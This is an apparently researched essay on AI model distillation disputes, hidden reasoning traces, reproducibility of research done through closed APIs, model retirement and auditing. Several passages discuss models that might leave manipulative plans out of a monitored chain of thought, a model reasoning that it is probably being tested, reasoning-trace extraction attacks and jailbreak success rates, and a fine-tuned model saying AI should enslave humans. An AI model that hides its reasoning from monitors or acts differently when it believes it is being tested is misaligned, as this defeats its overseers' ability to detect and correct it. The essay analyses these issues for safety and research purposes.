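Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all warned in February 2026 about attempts to copy their models' abilities. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning traces. On the day that report was published, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo about DeepSeek, complaining of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American companies (quoted in Taipei Times, 2026).

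Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

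Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published seven months later, gives much higher counts. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a rough daily average.

| Developer accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
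| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says Alibaba collected reasoning traces and used them to help train three generations of its Qwen models. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Some of the requests contained confidential material. This would be a serious deception of Moonshot's customers, even if distillation itself is acceptable.

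Outsiders can't check these figures, because the evidence is in Anthropic's private logs. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a student model improved. For example, Anthropic traced 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but Zhipu used most of them to tidy up text it had already extracted.

US security agencies support the general accusation. In a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese developers and describe distillation as the core of their strategy. Some of the details are odd, however. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, long after R1 was public. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the list can't be right as it stands.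 They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive licence, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under such a licence as authorised.

Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's first accusations in a long argument about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using stolen credit cards or false identities is fraud wherever that line is drawn. A company that pays for answers under its own name and trains on them commits a different wrong, breach of contract, using a technique that every large developer uses. Developers also trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

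### Do copied abilities come without the safeguards?

The Frontier Model Forum gives a safety reason for opposing adversarial distillation. A rival may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards against misuse.

The training process makes this plausible. A million transcripts of ordinary programming work will contain very few refusals, so a rival's student model trained on them will learn very little about refusing. The transcripts also don't include the teacher's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distilling a frontier model could help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contained little about either. It doesn't describe the experiment, but the result fits Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking skill after the company cut security material from its training.

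But a student that lacks its teacher's safeguards can still have others. Its developer can train it to refuse, add filters or, like Moonshot, remove dangerous material. The Forum writes only that rivals may copy abilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) made the narrower claim that companies had "in practice" released such models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. Outsiders can check that claim by testing the models.

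If it is true, the fault lies in how those companies release models. A developer that reached the same level through its own research and released its model without safeguards would create the same danger, while one that distilled Claude and added good safeguards would create less. Distillation adds to the danger by bringing capable, poorly guarded models to the public sooner than their developers could have built them alone.

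The earlier example with invented numbers shows how this turns a commercial loss into a safety loss. In that example, a developer that withholds every new model prevents 10 successful cyberattacks a month for each month that open-weight models lag behind. If the lag is six months without distillation and four months with it, distillation reduces the attacks prevented from 60 a month to 40. Stopping distillation would then prevent 20 more attacks a month, but only about two more if distillation saved rivals just a week. The strength of the safety argument therefore depends on how much time distillation saves, which Anthropic's counts of exchanges don't measure.

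Zhipu's campaign is the best evidence that the concern is more than theoretical. Before releasing GLM-5.3, which can turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, Zhipu set out to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. According to Anthropic, it began with Claude Fable but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they considered the safeguards weaker. If Anthropic's account is right, distillation may well have helped produce a dangerous open-weight model. The account also suggests that misuse filters on dangerous subjects can protect the most dangerous abilities from copying. A developer that cared only about misuse could concentrate on those subjects and worry less about the copying of ordinary skills, such as working with spreadsheets.

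Public complaints about distillation often combine commercial and security arguments. Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would speed up China's development of advanced hacking abilities and turn American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". ASIS International reports that an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that cheap copies could undermine the American market and that foreign companies could strip out security protections. The NSA, CISA and FBI emphasize American technological leadership. Google's security staff state the business interest most plainly. They call distillation a form of intellectual property theft and write that the risk falls mainly on model developers and service providers, and doesn't typically affect average users.

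Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to preserve its lead in AI, and distillation helps Chinese developers partly catch up. People who believe that an American lead makes the world safer will count this as a safety argument, while others will see a government and its companies protecting a shared advantage. The argument applies to all copied abilities, including harmless ones.

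### The hidden reasoning trace

OpenAI hid the reasoning trace from the day it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published before most of the public argument about distillation, names three considerations behind the decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace.

The monitoring argument is that a trace can reveal when a model is planning something its answer conceals, such as manipulating the user. This works only if the model writes its reasoning freely. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its trace polite and within policy, the model might learn to leave such plans out of the trace while still acting on them. But without that training, the trace may contain things OpenAI doesn't want customers to see, so OpenAI leaves it unedited and hides it.

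OpenAI has kept to the part of this plan that concerns training. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* repeats the company's commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. To test whether models could disguise their reasoning, OpenAI's researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with an added instruction about the reasoning trace, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. No frontier model obeyed more than 15.4% of the time, and telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the figure only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that following an instruction about lower case is very different from hiding a plot, but the result gives some reason to think that traces are still worth reading.

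None of this requires secrecy by itself, since OpenAI can read a trace and refrain from training on it whether or not anyone else can see it. Secrecy helps indirectly, by sparing the company complaints and embarrassing screenshots that might tempt it to make the traces presentable. This is a real reason to keep raw traces out of the ordinary chat window, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a researcher who asks for them and knows what they are. OpenAI lets anyone read the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, and Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 for months.

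Raw traces can also contain harmful details that the final answer leaves out. A model might work through the chemistry of a poison before refusing to answer. The risk of misuse is a reason to screen traces on dangerous subjects, as companies already screen answers, but it does little to explain why a customer can't see how the model debugged a payroll program. Competitive advantage explains that much better, since a rival would value the payroll trace as training material.

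OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace "has disadvantages" and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer. The loss has grown since then, because models now act as agents that run programs and change files over many hours. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions. If an agent deleted a company's backup files, the trace might show whether it had mistaken them for duplicates or had correctly identified them and deleted them to free up space. The company would fix these problems differently, but a short summary could easily omit which one had occurred. In OpenAI's own example, a model trying to manipulate a user, the evidence would be in text that the user had paid for but could not read.

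Summaries also make research harder, because they add a second system whose behaviour researchers can't see. If 100 of every 1,000 traces include a remark that the model may be taking a test, the summaries might preserve 60 of those remarks. If the company then improves its summariser so that it preserves 90, a researcher who reads the summaries would report a 50% rise in the model's awareness of being tested, although the model hasn't changed. Researchers also can't edit a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which is one of the main ways to find out whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Not all traces do, and that is a reason for more people to study them.

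OpenAI has given selected assessors different levels of access to its models' hidden reasoning at different times. When Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined o1 in 2024, it could not read this reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5's full reasoning traces to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR found passages in which the model reasoned that it was probably taking a test, a detail that a summary might omit. The arrangement covered one assessor and one model, and gave other researchers no right to the same access.

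The limits have become tighter for ordinary customers, who get at most a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. In August 2026 researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden traces from the three companies' models. The attacks stopped working after the researchers notified the companies, according to Willison's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that, with new defences, distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026), though it called the evidence early. OpenAI reported in November that attempts to extract protected reasoning in an internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

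Some of these defences also restrict honest users. OpenAI's API now discards the model's earlier reasoning if a customer edits a previous message in the conversation. Since Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic has not let new API accounts change the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning in a long conversation. Researchers can no longer change one sentence early in a conversation and keep everything else the same.

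A more troubling defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter" their replies, and Google's security staff mention defences that can degrade a student model's performance. According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation are huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities. Many academic experiments look similar on a smaller scale. If a company wrongly suspected a researcher, they could publish results based on altered answers and never find out.

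### Three tests of motive

A company's stated reason for a restriction doesn't reveal much when the restriction serves both safety and profit. The way the restriction works is better evidence, and three questions help to bring it out:

- Does the limit also bind vetted auditors who have promised confidentiality?
- Does it remain after equivalent information is public?
- Does it target people who misuse the model, or people who compete with the company?

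A company that restricts access only to prevent misuse has little reason to restrict auditors who work on its own machines and don't intend to attack anyone. A company that fears rivals or embarrassment has more reason to, because auditors change jobs and publish reports. Exempting auditors is weaker evidence of motive, since companies also share trade secrets with people they trust. Secrecy does little to prevent misuse when an equivalent is public, because attackers can use that instead. A ban on all competitors, including careful ones, can't be aimed only at misuse, even if it sometimes prevents it.

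Hidden reasoning traces look mostly commercial by these standards. METR's access to GPT-5 shows that OpenAI can share them safely with an auditor, so there must be some other reason when auditors don't get them. Attackers can already find plenty of examples of how a model reasons in the public traces from gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models, but a rival wants traces from the best model available. The new defences are also aimed at developers who train models, and the contractual bans apply to rivals regardless of their safeguards. Only the safety argument about speed still holds. It justifies stopping large-scale copying, but companies could still show complete traces to vetted researchers, or to customers who want to inspect a few hundred of their own.

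Safety and commercial interest both give a company reason to keep the weights of a leading model secret. Criminals and competitors would both like a copy, and nothing equivalent is public, so the second and third questions can't separate the two motives. The question about auditors is more useful. A company can reasonably refuse to give auditors a copy of the weights, because their theft would be disastrous. But Casper and colleagues' "de facto" white-box access would let auditors run their tests without taking a copy, so a company that refused this too would need a reason other than theft. That reason could be the cost of building a secure system for auditors or reluctance to let them look.

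The safety case for withholding a model's weights weakens as the model ages, because once anyone can download something stronger, the old weights give attackers almost nothing new. Companies still rarely publish them. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020 partly because of concerns about disinformation, and it did not release them when much better text generators became free to download. Two other reasons for withholding old weights have little to do with disinformation. The weights may still reveal something about a company's methods, which is a commercial concern, and they may contain personal information or copyrighted text that the model memorised, which is mainly a legal one.

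The safety case for secrecy is weakest for system prompts. Auditors could read them without any special equipment, and Anthropic already publishes its core ones. A competitor might borrow a few ideas about tone or formatting, but a prompt is a small part of what makes a product valuable. A company that keeps its prompt secret may just want to avoid arguments about the contents. In February 2025 users found that xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. It began publishing Grok's prompts three months later, after another unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

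## Can research done through an API be reproduced?

Suppose a team reports that a hosted model solved 70% of a set of chemistry problems, and a second team wants to check the result. The second team can rerun the problems through the API only while the company keeps that exact model online. It can more easily try them on other models to see whether the result holds more widely, but if those models score 40%, it can't tell whether the models differ or the original result was wrong. It could also try to explain why the model solves some problems and fails others, but that usually takes information that API customers never receive.

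Much research faces this problem. La Malfa and colleagues counted more than 15,000 articles from 2023 that contain the term "GPT-4" or "GPT-3.5", although many may only mention the models. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu and colleagues examined 255 papers on the two models and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test examples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI in ways that allowed the company to train on them. Later models might therefore do well on those benchmarks because they were trained on the questions.

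### What a closed model is good enough for

Whether a closed model will do depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, according to Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They cite several recent surveys showing that closed models are common in research and in many cases becoming more so, and they describe three problems with using them:

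- **Versioning:** the model behind a name can change or disappear, so an old result may say little about what the same name refers to today.
- **Credit assignment:** customers test a whole product, including hidden prompts and filters, and can't tell which part produced the result.
- **Information restriction:** customers receive text, while many research questions need the model's probabilities or internal activations.

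The table below restates their conclusions for six research goals.

| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Find a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how one model behaves | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
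| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, after dealing with all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

To deal with versioning, a company would have to let customers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time and give trustworthy assurances that it was doing both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all three.

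The top two rows don't need such help. If a model factors 17,063 as 113 × 151, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, and it doesn't matter which model found it or whether that model still exists. The same goes for a mathematical proof or a program that passes its tests. An existence proof is slightly weaker because readers have to trust the researcher's record, but one good record is enough to show that a system did something.

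Closed models are also the right choice when the product is what researchers are studying. In a 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. This shows that a conversation with a chatbot could change people's minds, but the next version might not have the same effect, and OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown.

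Safety research has a similar asymmetry. A successful attack proves that a company's safeguards could fail on that day. Many failed attacks are evidence that the safeguards hold, but only for the system tested, which the company may change the following week.

### Five hundred prime numbers

The best-known dispute about a changing model began in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the developer offers under a fixed name. They gave every snapshot 500 numbers, asked whether each was prime, and told it to reason step by step. The last column of the table comes from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models.

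| Snapshot | Correct answers | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 7.4% | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86.8% | 13 September 2024 |

Users had been complaining for months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and many took the study as proof. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They noticed that all 500 numbers in the study were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

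A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a share *q* of the test numbers are prime, and a model answers "prime" in a share *y* of cases without looking at the number. Its expected accuracy is

*qy* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *y*).

When every number is prime, *q* is 1 and the accuracy equals *y*. A model that always answers yes scores 100% and one that always answers no scores 0%, although neither has any mathematical ability. When half the numbers are prime, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of *y*.

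Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 labelled almost all of these prime as well, while the June version labelled almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even the March version of GPT-4 mostly did not carry out the steps in its step-by-step answers. For 19,997, it listed 33 possible divisors and stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any division.

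They distinguished capability, what a model is able to do, from behaviour, what it tends to do when asked. A model gets its capabilities mainly from the long, expensive first stage of training, which a company does once. Fine-tuning, which costs less and can be repeated often, then shapes its behaviour. On this view, OpenAI had changed GPT-4's tendency to guess yes but left its arithmetic ability roughly unchanged.

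A later version of the original study added its own set of 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. The March score is much better than guessing, while the June score is about what a model would get by always saying no. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, but the new set included them. So the March version could perhaps spot an even number or a multiple of five but not 113 × 151. If so, the June version had either lost this modest ability or stopped using it.

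Asking both versions of GPT-4 for the remainder of every division might have settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model which gave these remainders would clearly be doing the divisions. Both versions have now passed their shutdown dates. Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' replies, so anyone can still rescore the replies, but outsiders can't ask those models new questions or find out what OpenAI changed between March and June.

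The other tests in the study raise the same difficulty. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The researchers had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. On 100 questions that the model was supposed to refuse, a popular jailbreak got direct answers from GPT-4 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. A paper that accurately reported the March figure would have been badly out of date by June.

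James Zou, one of the original researchers, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Willison (2023) doubted that it had got worse but suggested that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

### How long a snapshot lasts

OpenAI kept GPT-4's March snapshot online for three years, but on Monday 20 March 2023 it gave researchers who used Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days' notice that it would shut the model down. Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, then called AI Snake Oil, reported 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts and described this as an undercount. Its post *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* points out that OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which did worse than Codex in some settings.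 After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex for a limited time. OpenAI lists a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for the main Codex model, so this extension probably lasted about nine months.

Companies now give more notice before shutting down a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. In October 2026, however, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of its most widely used models, on 14 January 2027. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

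Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Its *Model deprecations* shows that it announced Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired the model 61 days later, on 30 November, after 14 months of availability. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, and for most current models Anthropic promises only that it won't retire them within a year of release.

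Academic publishing is slow by comparison. A team that starts testing a model three months after its release, spends four months on experiments and writing, and waits seven months for peer review will publish 14 months after the release. If the model had been Sonnet 4.5, the paper would have appeared in the month the model became unavailable. The reviewers could have rerun the experiments, but most readers would have been too late to do so.

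Retirement also affects models that researchers have modified. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI closed the service to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. On 14 January OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and every fine-tuned version of it, after which nobody outside the company will be able to rerun the original experiment.

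The finding is much easier to reproduce than the original experiment. Betley and colleagues also found the effect, in a weaker form, in an open-weight Qwen model. Other researchers then produced it in far smaller open-weight models and looked for its causes in the models' activations. A closed model was enough to discover the effect, but outsiders needed open models to study its causes, and they can keep using those models after GPT-4o shuts down.

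### Can outsiders use the models that companies preserve?

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. From then on, the promise also covers models it uses heavily internally. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists the loss to research as one reason, along with safety risks and the models' possible welfare. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that practical access to old models was still missing.

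Almost all retired closed models are no longer available through an API, so experiments that used them can't be rerun. The exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model on the company's website, and others can request API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic doesn't commit to keeping other models available in this way, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

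The old model weights stored on Anthropic's servers still have some scientific value, because the company could one day use them to reopen a dispute like the one about prime numbers, or let someone else do so. Until then, outsiders are no better off than if the company had deleted them. The weights may also not be enough to recreate an old product, since the filters, prompts and serving software around them have changed too.

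La Malfa and colleagues raise a safety objection to keeping old versions online: attackers could keep exploiting a flaw in an old model after the company has fixed it in the successor. This is a good reason to limit who can use a recently retired frontier model, but a poor reason to withhold GPT-3.5. Cost better explains why companies retire models like GPT-3.5, and several proposals for long-term access try to reduce that cost.

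### Identical requests, different answers

Even a snapshot that never changes may give different answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models normally pick at random among the likely next tokens. For years, researchers who wanted stable results set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model would always pick the most likely token. La Malfa and colleagues cite reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave varying answers even at temperature zero.

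In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a test in which Horace He and colleagues sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight wrote New York City. The responses diverged further after that.

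The cause is how servers do arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. The team rewrote the software so that group size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. They could do this because they ran the model themselves, whereas an API customer has no influence over who else is using the server.

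Small differences in wording can add up to different scores. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on a range of tasks, using settings that should have removed all randomness, and accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

A researcher could easily mistake random variation in a model's answers for a change in the model. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the model always gets 120 right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its average score is 70%. The number of correct answers on the uncertain questions has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2, which is 1.6 percentage points on the whole test. If the researcher runs the test once in March and once in June, the two scores will differ by four points or more about 9% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Averaging ten runs on each date would make a difference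 that large very unlikely to arise by chance.

Repeated runs are therefore the best remedy, though they multiply the cost. Researchers are losing finer control over the models. Anthropic's newest API version, dated 21 October 2026, no longer accepts the temperature setting for any model, and Anthropic advises customers to guide the model through prompts instead. A researcher can't use the current version to follow the exact method of a 2024 paper that set the temperature to zero.

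### Which system produced the answer?

When a researcher compares two hosted models, the results may reflect hidden tools or prompts as well as the models themselves. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model did better at arithmetic once it could use a calculator. If one company's product has a hidden calculator and another's doesn't, a comparison will make the first company's model look better at mathematics than it is. Hidden system prompts can have a similar effect, because small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers considerably.

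Faults in the serving software can also change how a snapshot behaves while its name and weights stay the same. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three overlapping bugs had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher who tested that model in late August may have measured the bug's effects without knowing it until Anthropic published its report.

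Hosts sometimes serve something other than the model they name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The test compares repeated answers to the same prompts from an API and from a copy of the original weights. If the API is serving the same model in the same way, answers should be as similar between the two sets as they are within each set. In their study, 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models gave significantly different answers from Meta's own weights.

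A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because the host may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software. In either case, a paper that names only "Llama 3.1" as its model would be misleading.

Nobody outside the company has a closed model's original weights to compare with. Researchers can save a large set of answers and test later ones against them, which may show that something has changed but not what. A company could also deliberately make changes harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text struggle when a provider swaps in a compressed version of the same model or sends only some requests to a cheaper one. Comparing token probabilities works better when the provider offers them.

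Anthropic has accused Moonshot of secretly relaying customers' requests to Claude over a ten-day period. If true, this would be an extreme example of API users not knowing which model they are testing. A researcher who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during that period might have published Claude's results as Kimi's. A researcher who ran Kimi from downloaded weights would have avoided this problem.

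### What text alone leaves out

To answer many questions about a model, researchers need to know the probabilities of answers it almost never gives. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if "clothes" is the most likely word. A researcher with the weights can calculate these probabilities directly, but "leaves" and "water" may both be too rare to appear in the output of an ordinary API.

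Researchers can estimate a missing probability by sampling, but a small probability takes a great many answers to estimate. With *n* independent answers, the relative error in estimating a small probability *p* is about 1/√(*np*). If the model would write "leaves" once in 10,000 answers, a researcher needs about a million answers to estimate that figure to within 10%, but could compute it in a single calculation on a downloaded model.

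It is cheaper to ask the model which of two sentences is better, but this changes what the test measures, because a model may write grammatical sentences and still be poor at answering questions about grammar. Larger and more heavily trained models tend to answer such questions better, so the test could make closed models look better at grammar itself than they are.

A closed model's confidence is also hard to measure through an API. A doctor using a model to suggest a diagnosis would want to know how confident it is. The model can write "I am 90% certain", but this number may not match the probability it assigned to the diagnosis. Some APIs report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early rival from AI21 Labs, that let researchers look up the probability of a token they chose.

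### The protest over AlphaFold 3

A similar dispute in biology ended with much more disclosure. On 8 May 2024 Nature published a paper by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. The paper described the method in detail but did not include the code or weights. Scientists could use the model through a website that at first allowed ten predictions a day and did not let them test a potential new drug against a protein.

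Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter arguing that readers couldn't check or build on the work, and that Nature had ignored its own policy on sharing code. One of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, said he had asked for the code during peer review but never received it. Nature defended its decision and said it sometimes makes exceptions. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had been open about the commercial reason. The company wanted scientists to benefit without harming Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs.

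Days after publication, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 and let academic scientists apply to use the weights for non-commercial work only.

By then, other groups had begun to rebuild the model. Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery produced their own versions, and MIT researchers released Boltz-1 that same month, with its code and weights under a licence that permits commercial use. Chai Discovery reported that its model, Chai-1, correctly predicted how small molecules bind to proteins in 77% of cases on a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

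These groups didn't have DeepMind's weights, so they could not rerun its experiments. Instead, they followed its published method and got similar accuracy. Similar results from several teams are good evidence that the method works, and may be more convincing than a rerun with the original code, which can repeat the original mistakes. The groups could do this because the paper explained the design and most of the training data came from a public archive of protein structures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 disclosed neither the design nor the training data, so nobody could have attempted the same with GPT-4. A company that won't release its weights can therefore still make its scientific claims testable, although doing so will also help competitors, as DeepMind found.

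### Why open weights are not enough

Defenders of closed models can fairly reply that using an open-weight model doesn't by itself make a paper reproducible, and Michaelov and colleagues agree. Without knowing what the model trained on, researchers can't rule out that it had seen the test questions. Most open-weight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, don't publish their training data. A few projects, such as OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM, publish the data, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. Even these may not settle why a model behaves as it does, since a second training run with a different random starting point could turn out differently.

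Results from an open-weight model also depend on how it is run. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics contest through many hosts. Most scored 93.3%, Microsoft's service scored 80% and one host with a compressed version scored 36.7%. Microsoft traced its result to old software that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. A paper that used any of these services could have named its model correctly and still published a figure that others could not reproduce.

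Developers can also withdraw open-weight models. Microsoft took down WizardLM-2 shortly after releasing it in April 2024, because it had skipped a test for toxic output. Researchers who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, which is the main difference from Codex. With an open-weight model, researchers can address most of these problems themselves by saving a copy, recording the hardware and software, and publishing the code. With a closed model, the equivalent steps are up to the company.

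Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible. They would let reviewers reject a paper that relies on a closed model unless it justifies the choice and limits its claims accordingly. They don't accept better performance as a justification, because claims about closed models' performance suffer from the same three problems.

This advice suits a linguist studying how language models handle grammar, since an open-weight model will usually do. It suits safety research less well. Researchers who want to know whether the most capable systems deceive their users, or help people build weapons, can't assume that a weaker open-weight model behaves the same way. Closed products also have hidden parts, so tests of a bare model would miss some of what the products' hundreds of millions of users encounter.

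A careful study through an API can still support a limited claim about how a model behaved at a particular time, much as an opinion poll records what people thought in a particular week. The researchers have to name the exact model snapshot and the dates, repeat each request enough times to measure random variation, and publish every prompt and answer. Readers can then check the scoring and argue about what the answers mean, as they did with the prime numbers. If the same effect appears in an open-weight model, others can keep studying it there after the company shuts down the original.

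## What can an auditor find through an API, and what does deeper access add?

An auditor has to judge whether a system is safe enough for its intended use, even though people will use it in ways that nobody has tested. This is a broader conclusion than a researcher's report of how a model answered some questions in a particular week. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone rarely justify such a conclusion. They compare this kind of audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code.

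People can send a model far more prompts than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and harmless answers to those prompts can't rule out a fault. Standard test sets have missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model behave differently).

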